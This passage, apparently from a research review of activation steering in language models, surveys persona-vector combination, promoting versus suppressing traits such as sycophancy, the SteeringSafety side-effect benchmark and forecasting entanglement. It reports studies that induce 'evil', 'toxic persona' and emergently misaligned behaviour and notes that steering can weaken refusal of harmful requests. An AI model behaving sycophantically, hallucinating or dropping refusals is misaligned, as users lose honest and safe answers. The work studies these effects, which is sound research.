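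Feng and colleagues found that a combined vector can move its intended traits in the right directions, which is compatible with Bhandari and colleagues' finding that other traits move too. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports less interference when each new vector is trained with the earlier ones already active, so that the training accounts for how earlier edits change the model's activations.

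Combining two compatible vectors can also weaken both traits. Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, adding each vector at a strength of 2.5. Both traits remained strong in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both weakened substantially in 40. Those 40 pairs all combined two steerable traits and included no natural ones. But adding two vectors at full strength changes the model's activations more than adding one, so some pairs might have worked at lower strengths.

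Even a moderate mixture of two characters can sound more like both speaking at once than like a single character. *PersonaManifold* (2026) steered a model along a straight line between a conflict-averse paediatrician and a confrontational trial lawyer. At the midpoint, the model was asked how to respond to public criticism and said it "would both appreciate and challenge the criticism".

### A change of character or of style?

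In most of these studies, a judge model scores whether an answer expresses a trait. A high score could mean that the steered model would make different choices, or only that it describes the same choices in different words.

Sun and Zhang tested this with economic games, where a decision is easier to separate from its wording. In the Dictator Game, a player receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B gave $15 on average. With the altruism vector at a strength of 3, it gave as much as $55, and its reasoning mentioned kindness more and "utility" less. The vector therefore affected decisions as well as tone, although no real money was at stake.

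With their forgiveness vector, by contrast, the model's language was a misleading guide to its behaviour. In a trust game with a partner who had previously betrayed it, the model sounded more forgiving as the steering strength increased, and the judge's ratings rose, but it trusted the partner with less money. At high strengths, it often proposed sending about $30 as a cautious way to rebuild confidence.

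A good test of character would score decisions in a form that style can barely affect, such as an amount of money or a choice between two actions. It would use situations unlike those that produced the vector, so that the model couldn't succeed by repeating familiar phrases. It would also compare the vector with random vectors of the same length, a control that Zeng and colleagues acknowledge they didn't run.

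Another test is whether the trait persists when the prompt calls for a different one. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), explicit personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode the steering vectors. A trait that is so easily overridden is more like a default style than a stable character, though stronger vectors might have withstood the cues better.

Character also involves judging when a trait is appropriate. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, studied whether models comfort or challenge people based on each person's situation. They found that a model's activations on the prompt contained more information about which approach suited the person than its replies did. Steering changed how often the model comforted or challenged people, but it didn't reliably improve the advice. A fixed vector can make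 a model more confrontational with everyone, including people who need comfort.

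## Does steering toward a good trait work better than suppressing a bad one?

An operator who wants less sycophancy can subtract a sycophancy vector or add a vector for a trait such as honesty or scepticism. Neither approach works better in general, and with some vectors the two are the same operation.

### When the two are identical

Suppose researchers collect honest and sycophantic answers to the same questions, with average activations μ_hon and μ_syc. The honesty vector is μ_hon − μ_syc and the sycophancy vector is μ_syc − μ_hon, so each is the other multiplied by −1. It follows that

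h + α(μ_hon − μ_syc) = h − α(μ_syc − μ_hon).

Adding honesty and subtracting sycophancy produce the same activations at every token, and therefore the same text.

The two approaches differ if the good trait has a different comparison group. A role vector for a sceptic compares the sceptic with the default assistant, not with a flatterer. In the example below, the first number in each activation stands for deference and the second for scrutiny of the user's claims:

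| Answers | Average activation |
|---|---|
| Sycophantic | (3, 1) |
| Honest | (1, 1) |
| Default assistant | (2, 1) |
| Sceptic | (1, 4) |

The sycophancy vector is (2, 0), and subtracting it from the default assistant gives (0, 1). The sceptic vector is (−1, 3), and adding it gives (1, 4). Both lower deference, but only the sceptic vector raises scrutiny. The added scrutiny might help a model notice errors, or make it quibble with everyone.

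In real models, too, a good trait can be more than the opposite of a bad one. Vennemeyer and colleagues built a vector for genuine agreement in Qwen3-30B. It changed genuine agreement 2.9 times as much as the next most affected behaviour, so it wasn't simply the sycophancy vector reversed.

Ablating a bad trait differs from both operations, because it stops at zero and adds nothing in the trait's place. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, use a one-sided version when they train vectors for suppression:

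h′ = h − max(h·w, 0)w / ‖w‖².

One-sided ablation changes an activation only if its projection onto the trait vector is positive. With the earlier vector (0.6, 0.8), ordinary ablation moved the activation (−1, 0) toward the trait, but one-sided ablation leaves it unchanged.

### Sceptics and judges against sycophancy

In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues tested whether role vectors could replace a purpose-built sycophancy vector in Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. They used vectors for Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge, which Lu and colleagues had made without sycophancy labels and released in a library. The sycophancy vector was a contrastive activation addition (CAA) vector built from about 2,000 questions, each with a sycophantic and an honest answer.

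Subtracting that CAA vector is the same as adding an honesty vector, so the experiment compares two definitions of a good trait ("honest rather than sycophantic" and "sceptical rather than default") more than it compares promotion with suppression.

Each test question states a user's philosophical opinion and offers two answers, one of which agrees with the user. Kelkar and colleagues presented 300 questions with the answers in both orders, because Gemma had a 93% bias toward option A. Their main measure was the sycophancy logit:

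log p(agreeing answer) − log p(other answer).

Before steering, the average logit was 1.01 for Gemma and 3.00 for Qwen, so the agreeing answer was typically about 2.7 times as likely as the other for Gemma and 20 times as likely for Qwen. The sycophancy rate, the share of questions on which the model preferred the agreeing answer, was 59.7% for Gemma and 84% for Qwen. The table shows how each vector changed these figures:

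| Vector | Gemma logit | Gemma rate (points) | Qwen logit | Qwen rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, subtracted | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random (average of ten) | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

On average, the three roles achieved 68% of CAA's logit reduction on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. For the sycophancy rate, they achieved 103% of CAA's reduction on Gemma but only 62% on Qwen. Much of the gap on Qwen comes from Judge, which made the agreeing answer less likely but seldom changed which answer was most likely.

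On Gemma, the random vectors had little effect, and the three roles were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average, compared with only 1.0 to 1.7 on Qwen. Adding the random vectors to Qwen lowered the logit by 0.76 on average, and subtracting them lowered it by 1.10, which is more than half of CAA's effect. Some of the apparent steering effect on Qwen may therefore be a general result of disturbing the model.

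The role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the CAA vector, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.17. On Gemma, the similarities for the three critical roles were zero or slightly positive, so adding these vectors moved the activations, if anything, slightly toward CAA's sycophantic end. The reduction in sycophancy must come mostly from the part of each role vector that is perpendicular to the CAA vector. This doesn't establish that the role and CAA vectors work through different mechanisms, because later layers could turn their effects into similar changes.

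On Gemma, steering toward the agreeable roles Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator changed the logit by only −0.05, +0.10 and +0.05. This suggests that the roles don't simply turn agreement up or down, since agreeable roles would then have raised sycophancy. The Qwen results don't properly test this, because tuning resulted in steering away from Peacekeeper and Collaborator, and Pacifist made the model repeat "the truth that is the truth".

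A role's name also doesn't reliably indicate which steering direction will reduce sycophancy. Scientist and Contrarian vectors reduced it on both models, but Kelkar and colleagues had to add them on Gemma and subtract them on Qwen. Steering Qwen away from Contrarian lowered the logit by 2.27, the same amount as steering it toward Devil's Advocate. Kelkar and colleagues left Scientist and Contrarian out of the averages, so the 68% and 98% figures describe selected roles, not critical roles in general.

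*Playing Devil's Advocate* tested whether the steered model would dispute everything by giving Qwen eight true claims and eight false ones. Qwen gave the correct fact all 16 times without steering, and also with Skeptic, Judge or CAA. With Devil's Advocate it did so 13 times, and the other three replies were unclear. An earlier keyword-based count gave CAA only 9 correct answers, partly because it marked a plain statement that 2 + 2 = 4 as hedging. This probably explains why the paper's conference abstract reported a loss of accuracy with CAA. The corrected count still depends on one AI reviewer reading excerpts, most of them cut off at 500 characters.

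The main results come from multiple-choice questions, which can miss changes in written replies. When a user writing as John Locke argued for empiricism, Gemma steered with the Skeptic vector wrote "I must respectfully disagree", but its multiple-choice answer stayed the same. Kelkar and colleagues also didn't test general abilities or compare the roles with a persona vector for sycophancy.

### Why raw gains aren't comparable

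How much steering can change a trait's frequency depends on how common the trait already is. Qwen's sycophancy rate of 84%, for example, could rise by at most 16 points but fall by as many as 84. This difference in headroom, or room for change, can make steering in one direction look more effective than steering in the other, even when both are equally strong.

Converting rates to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), partly corrects for this. Suppose adding a vector raises a behaviour from 90% to 95%, and subtracting it lowers the behaviour from 90% to 80%. The changes are 5 and 10 percentage points, but the log-odds move by 0.75 and 0.81, so the two effects are nearly equal on that scale. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) uses log-odds to compare opposite influences on a model's choices. It then divides the difference between the two effects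 by their combined size, giving a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means the effects are equal. Log-odds are less useful for the trait scores that judge models assign, since a score of 90 out of 100 isn't a probability.

Gemma's starting rate of 59.7% left room to move in both directions, so a lack of headroom doesn't explain why agreeable roles had a weak effect on it. But adding good traits to an assistant often achieves little, partly because the assistant already shows them. Zeng and colleagues asked a psychologist which of 17 traits were desirable in a clinician. Before any steering, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b strongly showed six of the seven desirable traits and none of the ten undesirable ones. Steering Qwen3-8B toward the nine task-related traits raised scores by only 3.8 points on average, compared with 21.4 for general traits, which included sarcasm and sycophancy.

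An ordinary assistant may therefore have little room to show more of a good trait or less of a bad one. To measure suppression, researchers usually have to make the model misbehave first.

### Experiments that steer in both directions

Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) tested persona vectors this way in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*. They added the vectors under ordinary conditions, then subtracted the same vectors while a prompt told the model to show the trait. The percentages in brackets show how far steering moved the trait score, as a share of the distance it could have moved before reaching the limit of 0 or 100.

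| Model and trait | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, evil | 0 → 14 (14%) | 95 → 59 (39%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 17 → 62 (54%) | 98 → 79 (19%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 4 → 64 (63%) | 92 → 54 (42%) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, evil | 0 → 9 (9%) | 70 → 13 (82%) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, hallucination | 11 → 89 (88%) | 80 → 39 (52%) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, sycophancy | 4 → 90 (90%) | 65 → 11 (83%) |

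On both models, evil was easier to suppress than to induce, while hallucination and sycophancy were easier to induce. Safety training may make evil hard to induce. The comparison is somewhat biased against subtraction, because Perin and colleagues chose the strength that worked best for adding each vector and used the same strength to subtract it. Subtraction also had to counteract a prompt that demanded the trait.

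Their own method, tested separately, avoids the difference in prompts. It turns a steering vector into a permanent change to the model's weights, which they can add or subtract. On questions where users state opinions about language technology, Llama-3.1-8B agreed 95.3% of the time before the edit, 97.9% after adding the sycophancy edit and 92.1% after subtracting it. Subtraction had the larger effect in percentage points (3.2 against 2.6), but addition had the larger effect in log-odds (0.83 against 0.54), so which direction works better can depend entirely on the scale.

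*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* deals with headroom by using different models for adding and subtracting the "toxic persona" direction. OpenAI's researchers induced misaligned answers in GPT-4o by adding the direction. They then subtracted it from versions of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on bad advice or insecure code, and this suppressed the misalignment. In both cases they limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

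The two directions can also affect coherence differently. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B toward and away from six traits, including evil, sycophancy and humour. Coherence fell earlier and more sharply when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed one that a prompt had induced. General knowledge scores barely changed, even at steering strengths that made the text incoherent. Izawa and colleagues attribute the difference to how far steering in each direction moves the model from the text it normally writes.

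On this explanation, adding a vector isn't inherently riskier than subtracting one. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) found the reverse pattern with a vector for interrupting a task to help someone in need. Steering Dolphin-Llama-3.1-8B, a model without safety training, toward empathy succeeded 94.4% of the time. Steering it away led to empty replies, stray code and strings such as "move move move". Both results fit Izawa and colleagues' account, because chatbots ordinarily give people in distress helpful replies rather than callous ones.

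Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3-mini stayed coherent when steered in either direction, which Cadile tentatively links to safety training in Qwen's case. But the steering strengths weren't comparable across models. At layer 12 of Dolphin, empathetic and unempathetic texts were 0.99 units apart along the vector, so a strength of 10 pushed the activations about ten times that distance. At layer 16 of Qwen, the gap was 12.34 units, so even a strength of 20 pushed them only 1.6 times the gap. The stronger relative push may explain why Dolphin broke down, but not why it did so in only one direction.

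Removing a direction can fail to suppress a behaviour even when adding it produces that behaviour. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, prompted Gemma-2-9B-it to agree with users out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. Adding the main directions for each motive to an otherwise neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing the same directions from sycophantic runs had less than 7% of the effect of setting the whole layer to zero.

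Jain and colleagues conclude that the model represents sycophancy redundantly, so other activations can sustain it when these directions are removed. But they removed the directions at only one layer and one token, and removing them throughout the model might have had a larger effect. The percentages for adding and removing the directions also use different baselines.

Wu and colleagues trained one vector for each of several hundred concepts, mostly topics rather than traits, and used it to insert or suppress the concept. Their scores, from 0 to 2, combine success at this with fluency and how well the model followed the user's instruction. Suppression scored higher than insertion on Gemma-2-2B at layer 10 (1.21 against 0.76), but lower on Gemma-3-27B (1.03 against 1.27). The two scores have different baselines, since a model can often leave out a concept more easily than work one into an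 unrelated answer.

### When each approach has the advantage

The main argument for adding a good trait is that it specifies what the model should do instead of the bad one. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) builds steering vectors from features to promote and features to avoid. For one target, the promoted features clustered around praise and encouragement, while the avoided ones ranged from crime to humour. When there were few promoted features, adding more avoided ones made steering worse. The paper suggests that avoidance may be inherently less effective because "not this trait" covers a vast range of alternatives, including some the model needs to write coherently.

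Adding a good trait is therefore a good choice when the desired behaviour is specific and the model can already produce it but doesn't by default. Using a ready-made role vector also avoids the need to collect examples of the bad trait, although Kelkar and colleagues still needed sycophancy data to set the steering strength. Adding is less suitable when the good trait depends on detailed knowledge or a whole character, which Bas and Novak found harder to produce than a general disposition.

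Subtracting a bad trait's direction works better when the trait is frequent and moves the model far from its usual behaviour, as a hostile prompt or harmful training can do, because pushing the activations back toward normal is then less likely to damage the text. One-sided ablation may also suit a trait that appears only occasionally, since it changes activations on only one side of zero.

Subtraction is risky when the vector contains things the operator wants to keep. In the dual-stance test, it removed some justified agreement along with the sycophancy. *Personality Vector* (2025) reports a similar problem with vectors made from changes to a model's weights. Subtracting the vector for a high level of a trait lowered that trait, but the model's responses also began to include objections that it had no feelings. The vectors for different traits had much in common, including ordinary conversational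 habits and emotional expression, so subtracting any one of them made the model worse at conversation. Using comparison examples that lack the trait but are just as conversational would help.

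## What else changes when one trait is steered?

A steering vector usually changes more than its target. Steering against sycophancy can reduce justified agreement, and steering for faithfulness can make a model rely on irrelevant text. Those side effects are closely related to the target, but others are harder to predict. For example, steering against hallucination can shift a model's political answers. Ong and colleagues found significant links in 33% to 50% of the behaviour pairs they tested, depending on the model. Siu and colleagues built the SteeringSafety benchmark to measure side effects across many safety-related behaviours.

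### How SteeringSafety measures side effects

Siu and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to reduce hallucination and bias. Steering can also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, so refusal is the benchmark's third target. After steering one target, they compared the model's scores with its original ones on 18 datasets covering nine perspectives, or areas of behaviour. Besides the targets themselves, the datasets cover:

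- social behaviours, which are sycophancy, favouring the developer's own products, claiming human traits, and befriending users to keep them talking
- reasoning, with science questions from school level to expert level
- epistemic integrity, which means avoiding the misconceptions in TruthfulQA and keeping a text's meaning when rephrasing it
- normative judgement, which covers everyday morality and political views

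They compared five methods:

| Method | Direction | Change to the activations |
|---|---|---|
| DIM | Difference of means | Ablates the direction in every layer |
| ACE | Difference of means | Moves activations to the trait-free average in one layer |
| CAA | Difference of means from multiple-choice answers | Adds the vector in one layer, after the user's prompt |
| PCA | Main line of variation among all activations | Adds the vector in one layer, at every token |
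| LAT | Main line of variation among differences between random pairs | Adds vectors in several layers, at every token |

Two scores summarise each experiment. If y is a dataset's score before steering and y′ its score afterwards, then

effectiveness = (1/n) Σ (y′ − y), over the n datasets for the target, and

entanglement = √[(1/m) Σ (y′ − y)²], over the m datasets for everything else.

Suppose steering against hallucination raises the scores on two hallucination tests by 10 and 20 points. Its effectiveness is the average, 15. If four other scores change by −12, +4, 0 and −3 points, the squares of these changes average 42.25, and the entanglement is the square root of that, 6.5. Squaring keeps gains from cancelling losses, so even a helpful side effect raises entanglement. It also gives more weight to large changes, so the 12-point loss accounts for 85% of the sum of squares.

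### How well each target responded

Steering against hallucination gave inconsistent results. It hardly changed extrinsic hallucination in Gemma-2-2B or the Qwen models. In Llama-3.1-8B, CAA and PCA improved accuracy by about 50% relative to the unsteered model, but only to about 11% of 200 validation questions, which implies a gain of roughly 4 percentage points.

The best steering strengths also suggest that the vectors didn't capture extrinsic hallucination well. In eight CAA runs on five models, the best strength was positive five times and −3 three times. A vector that pointed from made-up answers to accurate ones should work with the same sign every time. When accuracy is this low, chance can easily determine which setting scores highest.

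Intrinsic hallucination was easier to reduce, but success again depended on the model. PCA and LAT reduced it substantially in Llama-3.1-8B and in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a smaller model that Siu and colleagues tested separately. In Gemma-2-2B, DIM with conditional steering reduced it by 54.5% on questions with inconsistent source texts. But averaged across both kinds of hallucination, four of the five methods made Gemma slightly worse in the standard setting.

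Effectiveness against bias was more consistent but always below 20%. Siu and colleagues suggest that the models may have had little bias left to remove. That explanation fits Llama-3.1-8B better than Gemma-2-2B, because the steered versions of Llama scored 90% to 95% on validation questions about implicit bias, compared with 75% to 79% for Gemma.

No method was best for every model and target. Siu and colleagues also divide effectiveness by entanglement to compare trade-offs, but a method that changes very little can get a high ratio. For example, LAT had the best ratio for bias on Qwen-2.5-7B, at 8.4, despite its low effectiveness.

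### Which other behaviours changed

The table shows entanglement in percentage points, averaged across methods and models. Bracketed figures give the share that came from harmful changes. Political views are left out because neither direction counts as harmful.

| Behaviour affected | Steering refusal | Steering hallucination | Steering bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
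| Normative judgement | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Hallucination | 3.2 (72%) | – | 2.2 (52%) |
| Bias | 2.8 (88%) | 2.9 (83%) | – |
| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |

Social behaviours were the most vulnerable, with declines of up to 76% in individual tests. These behaviours include sycophancy, so an operator who steers one trait may make the model more flattering without noticing. The results are less precise than the others because each social behaviour has only about 110 test prompts, and the judge, GPT-4o, agreed only moderately well with human raters in earlier work. Siu and colleagues advise reading the results as trends.

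Steering against intrinsic hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. The answers fluctuated most when Siu and colleagues didn't filter out disruptive interventions, a step described below. However, when asked to choose between two political statements, Llama gave no valid answer 67% of the time and Gemma 35% of the time across the standard experiments, so the researchers compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two options. The shifts indicate which statement a model would favour if it had to choose, but it might not express that view in conversation.

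Of the 990 side effects that Siu and colleagues classified, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes were also larger, typically almost twice as large as the beneficial ones, so they made up 84.3% of entanglement. Part of this imbalance may arise because a model that behaves well before steering has more room to get worse than to improve.

The side effects also depended on the method. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B against extrinsic hallucination, PCA reduced intrinsic hallucination as well, while CAA increased it. They also steered the models to give more moral answers, which improved Llama's morality score by up to 21.2% but barely affected Qwen-2.5-7B's. With ACE and CAA, this steering also reduced Llama's intrinsic hallucination, but it increased extrinsic hallucination and both kinds of bias.

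Results from one model may not apply even to others in the same family. In Qwen-2.5, DIM's ratio of effectiveness to entanglement for hallucination was 1.2 at 1.5 billion parameters, −1.9 at 3 billion and 0.5 at 7 billion. The negative value means that steering made hallucination worse. But social behaviours were the most sensitive to refusal steering at all three sizes.

### Filtered, unfiltered and conditional steering

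Most of these results come from the standard setting, which excludes any combination of layer and strength whose average KL divergence on ordinary instructions exceeds 0.1. Siu and colleagues then repeated the experiments without this filter, and again with conditional steering, which acts only on prompts that pass a test.

Without the filter, steering was more effective on two of the three targets, hallucination and refusal, but entanglement often more than doubled. For PCA steering of Llama-3.1-8B against intrinsic hallucination, the best setting that passed the filter had a strength of 1 and a validation score of 49.3%. Without the filter, the best setting had a strength of 3 and scored 65.5%. In other cases the filter made no difference. For explicit bias in Gemma-2-2B, for example, the search chose the same layer and strength for every method with or without it.

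Conditional steering was usually the most effective against hallucination, and it added only a little entanglement. But some serious side effects remained. When Siu and colleagues used it against intrinsic hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, the model showed far more explicit bias and became less moral.

Conditional steering did poorly against bias. Siu and colleagues attribute this to the test triggering too often, because bias questions resemble the ordinary instructions used to calibrate it. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the test separated questions about implicit bias from those instructions almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 0.96 to 0.97. The test may instead be detecting the multiple-choice format, which is common in the benchmark and presumably rare among the instructions. It would then trigger on many unrelated questions.

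### Is superposition the cause?

Siu and colleagues suggest that superposition may cause entanglement. In superposition, a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts' directions can't all be at right angles to one another.

Suppose a model with two numbers per activation represents three unrelated concepts with the directions (1, 0), (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, 0.87). Adding 2 × (1, 0) moves an activation by 2 along the first direction, as intended. It also moves the activation by 1 along the second direction and by −1 along the third, which strengthens the second concept and weakens the third. If another model arranged the same concepts differently, the same intervention would have different side effects.

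Superposition is consistent with how side effects vary between models and methods, but Siu and colleagues present it only as a hypothesis. To test it, researchers would have to isolate the overlapping components behind a particular side effect and check whether the steering vector acts on them. The evidence for superposition itself comes largely from small toy models.

Unwanted differences between the two sets of examples, or links that later layers create between behaviours, could also explain the results. Overlap between the vectors is unlikely to be the only cause, since Bhandari and colleagues' personality vectors interfered with one another even when they were at right angles.

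### Lost fluency, knowledge and reasoning

Reasoning entanglement stayed below 2% in SteeringSafety, but the model had to answer each reasoning question with a single letter, without working through the problem first. Siu and colleagues also tested reasoning over documents of up to 32,000 tokens, and no score changed by more than 6.1 percentage points, or 11 of the 180 questions. However, unsteered Llama-3.1-8B answered only 26% of these questions correctly, and guessing among the four options would give 25%, so steering could hardly lower its score.

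Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU can miss severe damage to a model's writing because the model only has to answer with a letter. When Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B strongly enough to make the text incoherent, MMLU scores stayed within 0.5% of the original for every trait except hallucination. Perplexity didn't reliably track the loss of coherence either. Scores on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, declined modestly, but only at strengths where coherence had already collapsed.

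Steering can do much more damage when the model has to reason in writing. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. It picks several directions from a dictionary that a separate network learned from the model's activations, and changes them all at once. They steered two Llama models toward 14 styles, such as humorous or empathetic, while the models wrote out their reasoning on 171 MMLU questions. A judge model scored coherence from 1 to 5.

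| Model | MMLU accuracy (%) | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.1 → 46.3 | 4.57 → 2.24 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 85.5 → 73.4 | 4.95 → 3.89 |

Accuracy fell much more with some styles than with others. Steering Llama-3.1-8B toward an "educational" style lowered its accuracy to 24.7%, about the level of guessing, while steering it toward a concise style left it at 60.8%. The larger model lost less accuracy, but still dropped 12 points on average.

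These losses matter to a user who needs an answer, but they don't necessarily mean that the models forgot facts. Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it didn't mark a final answer in the required format, which incoherent responses often failed to do. Coherence and accuracy were only moderately correlated, at about 0.3 for each model.

Answer length may explain much of the difference between these results. Steering changes a one-letter answer only if it shifts a single prediction enough to make a different letter the most likely. In a long answer, each steered token becomes part of the text that the model continues, so small errors can build up. Auto Steer also changes several directions at once, which may account for some of the damage.

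### How the losses grow with strength

At low strengths, the losses are often small. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that CAA lowered Llama 2's MMLU score by a couple of points at strengths of +1 and −1, although larger strengths visibly damaged its writing. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that steering moral judgements lowered MMLU scores by 1 to 3 points, even at the highest strengths tested.

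Text can also stay fluent under moderate steering. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), steering raised the mean perplexity of answers to 50 questions from 2.27 to between 2.48 and 2.60, as scored by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Fluency ratings fell by less than 0.2 points. The ratings are stronger evidence than the perplexity scores because incoherent text can have low perplexity.

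Coherence can fall abruptly when steering is too strong. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) added difference-of-means vectors to the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B and counted how many of 313 answers scored above 50 out of 100 for coherence. All 313 did at a strength of 1, 63 at a strength of 3, and 4 at a strength of 5. Steering so many layers at once probably made the decline steeper.

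Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, provide the broadest evidence that side effects grow with steering strength. They tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, for working a given concept into the answers of Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it, using up to 500 concepts. To measure side effects, they rescaled eleven measures, including fluency, knowledge, mathematics and social bias, to the same range and averaged them. For methods with adjustable strength, this average generally fell further as the concept became more prominent. A-PSR, one of the most effective steering methods, raised the concept score by 1.2 to 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 2, while the average of the eleven measures fell by 11% to 12% of the full range.

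Side effects can also be worse in languages other than English. Yang and colleagues compared English prompts with Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones on Gemma-2-2B-it. Each cell below gives the English score, then the average for the other languages, both on a scale from 0 to 2. ReFT-r1, RePS and A-PSR use trained interventions.

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
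|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 → 0.67 | 0.32 → 0.56 | 0.21 → 0.40 |
| RePS | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.48 → 0.82 | 0.17 → 0.43 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 |

Difference-of-means steering was as effective in the other languages as in English, but its side effects were more than twice as large. An operator who checked only the concept score would miss them. Some loss of relevance is unavoidable in this task, because the concept often has nothing to do with the user's question. That doesn't explain the loss of fluency, or why both losses were greater outside English.

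Very weak steering occasionally improves unrelated abilities. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* found small gains on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and suggested that weak vectors might act as beneficial noise. Yang and colleagues tested a similar effect on Gemma-2-2B-it by reversing the vectors. If the gains came from noise, the reversed vectors should have helped about as much. But some of the gains disappeared or turned into losses, which suggests that the vectors' directions affected performance.

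## Can side effects be predicted or reduced?

Operators can find side effects by steering a model and testing everything that might have changed, but each new vector requires many test runs. A forecast could show which behaviours to test first. Ong and colleagues measured thousands of side effects, then checked whether they could have predicted these from the unsteered model. Other researchers have tried to reduce side effects by steering fewer prompts, tokens or attention heads, or by choosing a less disruptive intervention.

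### How 67 behaviours affect one another

Ong and colleagues chose 67 behaviours from areas such as coding, tutoring, emotional support and safety, and built a difference-of-means vector for each. They steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B with each vector at five strengths, and generated four answers to each of 96 prompts at every strength, or about 128,000 answers per model. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

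For each pair of behaviours, they fitted a straight line to show how the score of one changed with the steering strength of the other. Multiplying the slope by the width of the usable range of strengths gives the total change in score. These changes form a matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each affected one. They kept only the rows for vectors that reliably changed their target behaviour, which left 52 rows for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen.

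The 33% to 50% of pairs with significant links amount to about 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points. A random vector changed scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. The strongest side effects on Gemma-3-4B included these:

| Steered behaviour | Affected behaviour | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining policies clearly | Taking initiative | +1.09 |
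| Working toward a resolution | Giving examples | +1.04 |
| Making code more secure | Taking initiative | +0.92 |
| Giving minimal answers | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Explaining policies clearly | Writing punchy copy | −0.89 |

Most of these changes fit one pattern, which explains about 64% of the variance in each model's matrix. Some vectors make the model take more initiative, explain more and give more examples, while others make it terse. Answer length accounts for at most 19% of the variance, so the pattern isn't just longer answers getting higher scores. It also barely exists without steering, since the largest pattern in the scores of unsteered answers explains only 8.6% to 10.0% of their variance.

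An operator could therefore start by checking whether a vector makes the model wordier or terser. But about half of the significant side effects came mostly from something other than a change in wordiness. This was especially true of changes in safety behaviours on the Gemma models.

### Why similar vectors can have opposite effects

Ong and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between two steering vectors is a poor predictor of side effects, although researchers often expect little interference when it is low. It explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects, and the best of several refined versions explained 23%. Similarity to a refusal vector was also nearly useless for predicting how steering would affect refusal, so a low value isn't evidence that a vector is safe.

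Side effects are hard to predict partly because they can depend on which of two behaviours the operator steers. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Perhaps a thorough answer has room for caveats, while an answer focused on uncertainty covers less of the question. The two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs where both were significant. These signs were also reliable. When Ong and colleagues randomly split the prompts in half, both halves gave the same pair of signs at least 95% of the time.

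No symmetric measure can predict both effects in such a pair. Cosine similarity, for example, is the same from A to B as from B to A, so it gives the same prediction for two effects that go in opposite directions.

### Forecasting from the unsteered model

To make a forecast that can differ between the two directions, Ong and colleagues represent the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently. The steered behaviour is represented by its steering vector v, and the affected behaviour by a probe r, which recognises that behaviour in ordinary text. They record activations at the layer where they steer and at another layer four or five layers later, then fit a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. The forecast is

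predicted side effect = ⟨Wv, r⟩,

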